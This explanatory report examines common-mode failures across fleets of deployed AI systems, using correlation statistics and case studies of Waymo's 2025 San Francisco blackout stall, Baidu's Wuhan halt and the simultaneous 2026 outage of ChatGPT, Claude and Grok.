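# Finding the rare events that hit every deployed AI system at once

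## What makes a simultaneous failure different from many separate ones

Companies usually run many copies of an AI system at once. A robotaxi operator puts the same driving software in all its cars, and a chatbot provider runs many sessions of one model. Each running copy, such as one car or one chat session, is an instance, and all the instances in use at a given time form a fleet. An instance can fail alone because of something specific to its situation, such as an odd junction or a confusing question. In a shared failure, many instances or many rival systems fail at once from one cause. The cause is often a common shock, an event that changes conditions for many instances at the same moment, such as a storm or a market crash.

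Engineers call this problem common-mode failure, and insurers call it accumulation risk, the risk that a single event triggers claims on thousands of policies. AI evaluators have mostly overlooked it. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, observed that machine learning researchers traditionally study one model at a time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, makes a similar criticism. Standard evaluation checks whether a single deployment improves on a baseline, so a model can score highest on every test and still add shared risk to each system that uses it.

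### Two fleets with the same score

Two hypothetical fleets have 10,000 instances each, and every instance has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. In the independent fleet, each instance fails or works regardless of the others, so about ten fail each day, and rarely fewer than four or more than eighteen. In the all-or-nothing fleet, all 10,000 instances fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and all of them work on the other days.

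An evaluator who kept records for long enough would count an average of about 3,650 failures a year in each fleet and report the same failure rate, 0.1%. The fleets differ only in when their failures happen, which an average doesn't show.

Simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones if harm grows faster than the number of failures in a day, which seems likely for many systems. A towing company can fetch ten stalled cars, but 10,000 stalled cars block the streets that the tow trucks need. If harm grew with the square of the daily count, the all-or-nothing fleet would do about 900 times as much harm as the independent one. If harm were proportional to the count, the two fleets would be equally bad in the long run and the average would be a fair summary. Simultaneous failure also makes some backups useless. An operator who pairs an instance with a second copy of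 itself loses both on one day in a million if the copies fail independently. In the all-or-nothing fleet, the operator loses both on one day in a thousand, which is as often as a single instance fails without a backup.

### Correlation and the effective number of instances

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between instances, r, measures how far two of them tend to fail on the same days: it is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. For N instances that each fail with probability p, the variance of the daily number of failures (the average squared distance from the mean) is

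Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008) give an equivalent formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, and mention loan defaults and data-storage breakdowns as cases where such correlations matter. In the formula, each instance contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of instances contributes r times that amount. A fleet of 10,000 has nearly 100 million ordered pairs, so even a weak correlation can outweigh all the individual variances combined.

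Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of the fleet that fails. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), a paper on pools of loans, splits this variance into a part that shrinks as the pool grows and a part, equal to r times p(1 − p), that doesn't depend on the pool's size.

A second formula gives the number of independent instances that would carry as much information about the failure rate as the correlated fleet does:

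N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

It comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965. For 10,000 instances with p = 0.001, the two formulas give these values:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily failures (the mean is 10) | Effective number of instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 316 | 1 |

If the correlation between instances is r = 0.01, too weak for anyone to notice by watching two cars, 10,000 instances provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Enlarging the fleet hardly helps, because the effective number of instances can never exceed 1/r, or 100 in this case.

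Researchers have applied the same formula to panels of different AI models to measure failure overlap (how much more often two systems fail on the same inputs than chance would predict). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent models. A method that does not assume equal correlation between all pairs gave 2.16. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a larger gap between measures. Its ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones by Kish's formula but 6.74 by a related measure, which suggests that no single common component accounted for their shared errors.

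A single value of r also doesn't determine how many instances fail on the worst day. In one fleet, about 110 instances might fail on one day in eleven and none on the other days. In another, about ten might fail on an ordinary day and the whole fleet might fail once in about 270 years. Both fleets have p = 0.001 and r = 0.01. Hisakado and colleagues note that fixing the full distribution for N interchangeable outcomes takes N conditions, and p and r supply only two. A measured correlation is therefore good evidence that failures cluster but a poor guide to the size of the largest cluster.

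In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, use a method from the study of bank risk. In their model, the harm from each instance is the sum of a rare shock that hits the whole fleet and a term that varies independently between instances. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes. They prove that as the fleet grows, the independent terms average out but the common shock does not shrink.

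Over its worst 1% of days, the independent fleet loses an average of about 19 instances a day, or 0.19% of the total. In 1,000 typical days, the all-or-nothing fleet has one day with 10,000 failures and none on the others, so its worst ten days average 1,000 failures, a tenth of the fleet. If both fleets grow to 100,000 instances, the independent fleet's share falls to about 0.13%, while the all-or-nothing fleet's remains a tenth. However, the theorem takes the probability of the shock as given, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such quantities as a hard and partly unsolved problem.

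### How little a clean month proves

Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances for thirty days and none of them fails. Similarly, when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, researchers do not conclude that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three": if an event did not occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in n independent trials. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

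Thirty days without a failure across 10,000 instances make 300,000 instance-days, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per instance per day. That bound is valid only if the instance-days are independent. For a common shock that hits the whole fleet, the company has run only thirty trials, one per day, because all the instances were exposed to the same weather, power supply and news. The bound is then 3/30, or 10% per day (9.5% without the rule's approximation). A fleet that went down completely once a fortnight, on average, would still have about one chance in nine of going thirty days without an outage.

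The all-or-nothing fleet would pass such a month-long trial 97 times out of 100. If it passed, an owner who treated the instance-days as independent would report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is a hundred times higher. The independent fleet would have about 300 failures in the same month, so a buyer who compared the two trials would almost certainly choose the all-or-nothing fleet.

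Other fields treat this as a problem of clustered samples. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients in a medical practice are identical, measuring more than one adds nothing, so the effective sample size approaches the number of practices. For a fleet that faces common shocks, the cluster is the day instead of the practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found clustered samples wrongly treated as independent in AI testing too, where a benchmark may include many questions about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were assumed to be independent and 1.34 points after correction. In banking, *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) calls it unrealistic to assume that defaults are independent,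 and instead uses a model in which one common factor affects all the borrowers, which greatly widens the spread of possible outcomes.

Adding instances therefore doesn't tighten the bound on how often a common shock occurs, and adding days tightens it only slowly. To get the bound below one day in 1,000, a company needs 3,000 days without a fleet-wide failure. That takes more than eight years, and the company will probably have replaced the software several times by then. Days are also not fully independent of one another; for example, a run of thirty days in July will not include an ice storm.

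The quicker way is to simulate the shock. The daily probability that a blackout brings down a fleet equals the probability of a blackout multiplied by the probability that the fleet fails during one. Power companies' records can provide an estimate of the first, so the test only has to estimate the second. Suppose a city has a blackout on one day in 1,000, and a company's fleet survives 300 varied simulated blackouts. By the rule of three, the chance that the fleet fails in a blackout is below 1%, so the daily chance of a fleet failure caused by a blackout is below 1 in 100,000. Getting equally strong evidence from daily operation alone would take 300,000 days without a fleet failure, or about 820 years.

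This works only as far as the simulated blackouts resemble real ones, and it covers only blackouts. Thirty real days provide weak evidence, but that evidence covers every kind of shock that might have struck in that month, including kinds nobody thought to simulate.

### Four routes to a shared failure

A tester can choose which shocks to simulate by asking what the instances have in common. The four main possibilities are their surroundings, a service they depend on, their software, and the people or systems that help them when they get stuck.

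Instances in the same surroundings meet the same unusual conditions at the same time, as when a blackout in San Francisco stopped Waymo's robotaxis. The surroundings need not be physical. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report on insurance for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. It gives the example of a court ruling that widens the liability of AI developers and so raises the expected losses of many unconnected companies overnight. The report classifies cases where one outside trigger harms separate deployments as "correlation". A test for this kind of failure has to change the conditions for all the instances at once.

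A shared dependency is a service, supplier or team that many instances need in order to work. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, and a region-wide outage at any of them could take a substantial fraction of those agents offline. Questioning the model would not reveal this danger, because the agents could be faultless. Rival products can also go down together if they rent from the same supplier. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep a backup with a second model provider. This limits the damage, but how much depends on whether the backup runs in a different cloud and can handle everyone's traffic at once.

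Instances that run the same model or software share its flaws. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues use the case to show how one provider's decision reaches every application built on its model, and they estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in an upstream model strikes all its users simultaneously "with no exogenous trigger". A weather forecast can warn a company of a storm, but the company gets no comparable warning of a bad update. An update also weakens the evidence from earlier days without failures, because that evidence came from a different version.

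Finally, simultaneous failures can overwhelm limited support. Suppose each of 10,000 instances needs ten minutes of a human operator's time once a day, and the requests arrive evenly around the clock. On average, about 69 operators are busy, so a staff of 100 on duty at all times can easily keep up. Then something unusual makes every instance ask for help within the same hour. The 100 operators can clear 600 requests an hour, so the last instance waits nearly seventeen hours. Testing one instance with a free operator would have gone well every time, because no single request was difficult. Nagaraj and Lee model the same effect by assuming that, in a stressed state, the possible harm from each agent rises just as the controls around it weaken, because human review "saturates". The limited support can also be technical, such as a backup server with room for a tenth of the usual traffic.

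One event can cause failures by several of these routes. A storm may confuse the instances, cut the mobile network they rely on and overload the operators with calls. Testing each effect separately could miss problems caused by the combination.

Failures can also spread between instances, for example when a compromised agent sends a malicious instruction to others. Nagaraj and Lee model this as epidemiologists model infection. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small; if it compromises two, the outbreak can reach about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated segments would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 8% of the fleet. It would not protect against a common shock that reaches every segment, so a tester needs to know which mechanism is involved before recommending a fix.

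### Scenarios, stress tests and red teaming

A scenario is a set of conditions under which testers run a system, such as a four-hour blackout across one city on a weekday evening. A stress test checks whether a system survives a chosen severe scenario. Red teaming is a search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail.

In a stress test, someone chooses the scenario in advance, while red teaming can uncover conditions nobody anticipated. Either can be applied to one instance or a whole fleet, but Trout and colleagues report that red teaming of AI agents "overwhelmingly focuses on single agents". They also say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources. Without those figures, a tester can write a severe scenario but has little basis for estimating how many agents it would affect.

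## The San Francisco blackout that stopped Waymo's robotaxis

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. State regulators later questioned Waymo about the incident and city supervisors held a public hearing, so the evidence is unusually detailed. Most of it suggests that the cars stopped because hundreds of them asked a limited team of people for help at the same time.

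### The day, hour by hour

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing on 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. The filing covers noon to 11 pm, when 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point.

Some traffic signals were already dark at noon, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them and kept carrying passengers. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because the blackout had also reached its own buildings. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above the usual level, and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and began parking cars or calling them back. Service resumed the next day, except in the areas still without power.

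Waymo does not explain why the surge came about five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set just before 5 pm, which may have made junctions harder for the cars to judge, but Waymo published no breakdown of the requests that could confirm this.

Over the eleven hours, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the logged stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops. Other drivers' erratic behaviour, congestion or routine situations such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle may have caused some of them.

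The number is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Waymo normally keeps its data on stops confidential, so outsiders cannot compare 1,593 with the figure for an ordinary Saturday. The count also treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The SFCTA reported the number of stops as the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. There were 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average.

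### One team of remote staff for every car

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are trained to do. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and then waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

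The agents advise the cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That figure is from 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, and Waymo has not published one for the day itself. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

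By a rough calculation, a surge in requests could overwhelm such a team. If each of the 829 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent one minute, that makes 829 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy about 14 agents. At ten requests per car per hour, the work would occupy about 138 agents. The other 2,171 cars, in other cities, would occupy another 36 agents if each sent one request an hour.

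| Requests per hour from each of the 829 cars | Agents needed for those cars | Agents needed for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 |
| 2 | 28 | 64 |
| 3 | 41 | 78 |
| 5 | 69 | 105 |
| 10 | 138 | 174 |

On these assumptions, 70 agents can keep up until the cars in the blackout make about 2.4 requests an hour each. Both the request rate and the one-minute handling time are guesses. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo told Congress that its agents provide guidance within seconds of a request (*Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving*), so one minute may be an overestimate for ordinary requests. The table also assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road and that any agent can help any car.

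A company also needs more agents than these averages suggest, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, a formula that call centres use (Erlang C) gives an average wait of about five minutes with 14 agents and less than a second with 20. A team that answers almost instantly on ordinary days can therefore still be close to the point where long queues form.

Erlang C assumes that new requests keep coming however long the queue gets, which is wrong in a serious overload because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Suppose the 829 cars request help after every six minutes of driving, on average, and 34 of the 70 agents are free to help them. Each car then gets help about once every 24 minutes, of which it spends six driving, about 17 waiting and one being helped. At any moment about 200 cars are moving and about 625 are stopped. Every stop in this example ends with the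 car driving on by itself, so Waymo's figure of over 96% would be compatible with severe gridlock.

The real overload was probably much milder than that. If the cars made their 7,000 crossings over 11 hours, they averaged about 640 an hour, and 11 agents could have kept up even with a one-minute request at every crossing. To overwhelm the team, the requests must have been heavily bunched or slow to handle, the cars must have sent repeated requests or requests about other things as well, or far fewer than 70 agents must have been available. Waymo has not published the figures that would show which of these happened.

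Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

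### What happened to the emergency services

The blackout also overwhelmed Waymo's phone line for police, firefighters and other emergency staff. Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management told the supervisors at the hearing on 2 March 2026 that city dispatchers had called the line 31 times. In at least one case, emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

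The SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo cars needed manual retrieval at least 63 times, and emergency workers handled at least two of those retrievals.

Waymo had told the commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, said of the long waits, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard."

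Before Waymo described the backlog, some experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He instead called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once.

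Koopman also thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. If the problems began at 5 pm, when the requests surged, suspending immediately would have gained 55 minutes. Waymo had an earlier warning at about 3 pm, when it knew the blackout was serious enough to disrupt its depots. Suspending the service then would have given it two hours to clear the streets while its cars were still crossing dark signals without much trouble.

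### Waymo's fixes and the earthquake question

Waymo made two technical changes within six weeks. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also promised to stay in communication with the city during large events, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

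Marking a region should work well against a repeat of the same blackout, because it removes the requests that caused the queue, but it also removes a human check from hundreds of cars at once. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, no agent will catch the mistake. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that the cars can manage alone, since agents confirmed an unknown share of them. Neither change adds staff. The SFCTA reported that Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity.

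Koopman worried more about an earthquake. In a Reuters analysis republished by Insurance Journal (2025), he argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some sort of proof that companies could handle one. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the mobile network and block roads within a minute. Without a network, Waymo could not tell its cars about the blackout or answer their requests. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. The office pointed out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help.

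Koopman and Missy Cummings, another expert on autonomous vehicles, told Reuters that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). The queue calculation supports this recommendation, because a rule that makes a car wait for confirmation is a sensible precaution in a small fleet but can block a city's streets when the fleet is ten times larger.

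### Wuhan: a halt without a blackout

Late on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cause was still under investigation the next day, and Baidu had not commented.

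Baidu's failure was similar in scale to San Francisco's, but the police reported no blackout, storm or other outside event. "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, in a central server or in the connection between them. In any of these cases, hiring more remote staff or watching for power cuts would not have prevented it. To find such a fault beforehand, testers would have had to switch off or corrupt each central service in turn and check whether the cars could still pull over.

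Chinese regulators reacted far more strongly to Baidu's failure than American regulators did to the San Francisco blackout. A few weeks later, China suspended all new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that robotaxi companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension applied to the whole industry, including companies whose cars had not stopped. In the United States, no federal regulation followed the blackout. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, but because of other incidents, such as cars driving into construction zones.

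### Fireworks in July and floods in November

Two more events in San Francisco soon tested what Waymo had learned. On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around the nearby Presidio and Crissy Field, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

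Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures caused the jam, so a message about dark signals could not have helped. Some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, according to ALT 98.7 FM's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). Electric cars stuck in the same jam can run low at about the same time. Remote staff can't move a car with a dead battery, so the shortage was now of charge and tow trucks rather than staff.

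Waymo was not solely to blame. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that the public also questioned the city's planning and crowd control. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company had successfully supported other major events, including the football World Cup. Still, the date and place of the fireworks were public, so this shock was easier to prepare for than a substation fire. Waymo could have limited how many of its cars entered the area and required a minimum battery charge for those that did.

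In a letter to the state's transportation secretary a few weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wanted companies to prove, before deployment, that their cars could cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first one can't handle a situation, the others stop behind it. The line then blocks the road, even if every other car in it could have handled the situation.

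Waymo handled the storm of 18 November 2026 somewhat better. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours beforehand and scaled back its operations before stopping them. Even so, a car stopped in one of the few passable lanes of flooded Oak Street at about 10:20 am and made the traffic worse. Another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 am.

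That was about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car stopped, but there were signs of trouble earlier. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger, Edward Frazer, who posted at about 10:20 am that he had already spent an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times. Frazer could no longer reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. If he was right, the storm overloaded human support, as the blackout had eleven months earlier. But this is one passenger's guess, and Waymo's rider support team is separate from the agents who advise the cars.

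Before the next storm, Waymo acted even earlier, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November and citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause had no set end, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Cars in a depot can't block a flooded street, so pausing service reliably prevents shared failures that can be forecast, but it doesn't help with an earthquake or a substation fire. Pausing also does more harm as more people rely on robotaxis, because the service disappears just when some of them may need to leave.

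### A test that would have found the fault

Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the December problem, because an agent would have been free to answer. Smaller outages misled Waymo for the same reason. Suppose each affected car meets ten dark signals an hour, with the other assumptions as before. If an outage affects 100 cars, 70 agents can keep up even if every car requests help at every signal. With 829 cars, the agents fall behind once the cars request help at more than about one signal in four.

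Waymo could have done this calculation before December using its records of smaller outages, which would have included how often cars requested help at dark traffic signals and how long agents took to answer. It could then have increased the number of affected cars in the calculation until the agents could no longer keep up, and checked whether a plausible blackout could affect that many.

The next step would be a drill with real staff. Agents on an ordinary shift would receive simulated requests at the rate expected in a blackout across a third of the city. Meanwhile, callers would ring the emergency hotline, part of the depot would lose power and the retrieval crews would have to allow for gridlock. The testers would measure the longest wait, the number of cars that would have blocked a lane for more than two minutes and the time managers took to suspend the service. They would need to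 agree in advance on what counts as a failure, such as an emergency call that goes unanswered for a minute.

Others had suggested such exercises before the blackout. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, co-wrote a paper dated 14 October 2025 urging regulators to make robotaxi companies join simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. Smith recalls that he and Wansley had called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews". A federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for transport emergencies in late 2024.

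The events of July and November seem to be good reasons to repeat the drill with other causes, such as closed roads around a fireworks show, low batteries or flooded streets. Waymo's cars may no longer need to request help with dark signals in a blackout, but other problems could still lead many of them to request help at once.

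## The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco all belonged to one company, but rival companies' systems can fail together too. On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all went down within an hour and a half. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. A business that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT needs to know whether the two failed together by chance or because they rely on something in common.

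### What failed, and when

Most of the times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) preserves the times of OpenAI's updates. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) described the recovery at 8:49 am. The end of Grok's outage is its start time plus three hours and 37 minutes, the length that eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* took from SpaceXAI's incident record.

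| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 am | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 am | Grok's outage begins |
| 7:43 am | Some users can no longer reach ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 7:58 am | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 8:17 am | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 8:49 am | Most Claude models are back, but not Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| 9:16 am | Claude's outage ends |
| 9:55 am | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
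| 10:07 am | Grok's outage ends |

All three services were failing for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17. OpenAI later recorded another period of errors, so the full overlap may have been longer. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never reported an outage.

The companies gave brief explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. SpaceXAI said that its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee, had an outage, and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI did not say what caused the outage or who the partners were.

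Nobody had established a common cause by the next day, when Xinhua compared these statements. CircleID reports that Ars Technica checked the status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, large suppliers that might have connected all three services, and found no major incident.

The case for a link between Claude and Grok is much stronger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a Memphis data center where SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the site's capacity. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which shows that the deal also covers a second site, Colossus II, and costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. Claude's errors began within seven minutes of Grok's, which is consistent with one fault in Memphis hitting both.

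This evidence is still circumstantial. Claude failed first according to the published times, but such times are often approximate. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the fault could have been elsewhere.

### How surprising was the overlap?

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for the Claude website, so each was down roughly 0.5% of the time. If Grok was down equally often, and the three services fail independently with outages equally likely at any hour, then all three are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the time. That is one part in eight million, or an average of about four seconds a year.

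Those seconds would come in rare, long episodes. An overlap starts when one service fails while the other two are already down. If p is the share of time each service is down and d is the average length of an outage, overlaps start at a rate of 3p³/d. For two-hour outages, that is about once in 600 years.

Yet Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a similar morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages. Two such mornings in 27 months are strong evidence that the calculation is wrong somewhere, but they do not show that the services share a supplier, because several other assumptions could be wrong instead.

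One doubtful assumption is that outages are equally likely at any hour. Engineers tend to release changes on weekdays, when demand is also high. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) found that incidents peaked on Wednesdays at Anthropic and Thursdays at OpenAI, but it covers only one month. If all the downtime fell in the same 40 working hours each week, the expected overlap would rise from four seconds a year to about 70 seconds, and an overlap would occur about once in 35 years. The real effect is probably smaller, because some outages happen outside working hours, such as OpenAI's before 5 am on Saturday 25 July 2026.

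The definition of "down" matters more. IsDown counted 88.8 hours of incidents at Anthropic that January and 44.8 hours at OpenAI, or about 12% and 6% of the month. Most were minor, and so was OpenAI's incident on 3 September, according to Pulsetic. If every posted incident counts as downtime and Grok is still down 0.5% of the time, chance alone would produce about 19 minutes of triple overlap a year. The four-second figure was calculated with a strict definition of downtime, but the event itself was counted using a loose one. Uptime varies with the definition even on OpenAI's own status page, which has shown 99.95% for ChatGPT conversations and 99.26% for all of ChatGPT's components together.

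If the Memphis outage did take down both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence left to explain is that ChatGPT was down at the same time. Claude was down for nearly three hours. With ChatGPT down 0.5% of the time in two-hour outages, the chance that one of them would overlap with Claude's is about 1 in 80, which is unlucky but not remarkable.

The outages might not have been a coincidence either, because users who leave one service can overload the next. ITPro reports that some people on X suspected this on 3 September. In the June 2024 episode, Perplexity displayed an over-capacity message amid a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday. OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out a surge, since a routing fault and an overload can occur together. For example, OpenAI (2026) traced a 40-minute failure on 14 July to a routing change that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

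However, ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's, and many users looking for a substitute would have switched sooner. OpenAI's records for that morning would show whether traffic surged before the routing error.

### Two outages with published causes

Amazon and Cloudflare each published a detailed account of a large outage in late 2025, so it is much clearer how each fault reached the AI services.

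Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two of its automated programs were updating the internet address records for its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. One program ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB there with no address. Software that needed the database could not find it for nearly three hours.

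The outage continued after the address was restored because the AWS system that manages physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost track of many of those servers. When the database came back, this system tried to re-register so many servers at once that registrations expired before it could finish. Customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until the following afternoon, about 14 hours after the first fault. Perplexity was among the AI services that went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS.

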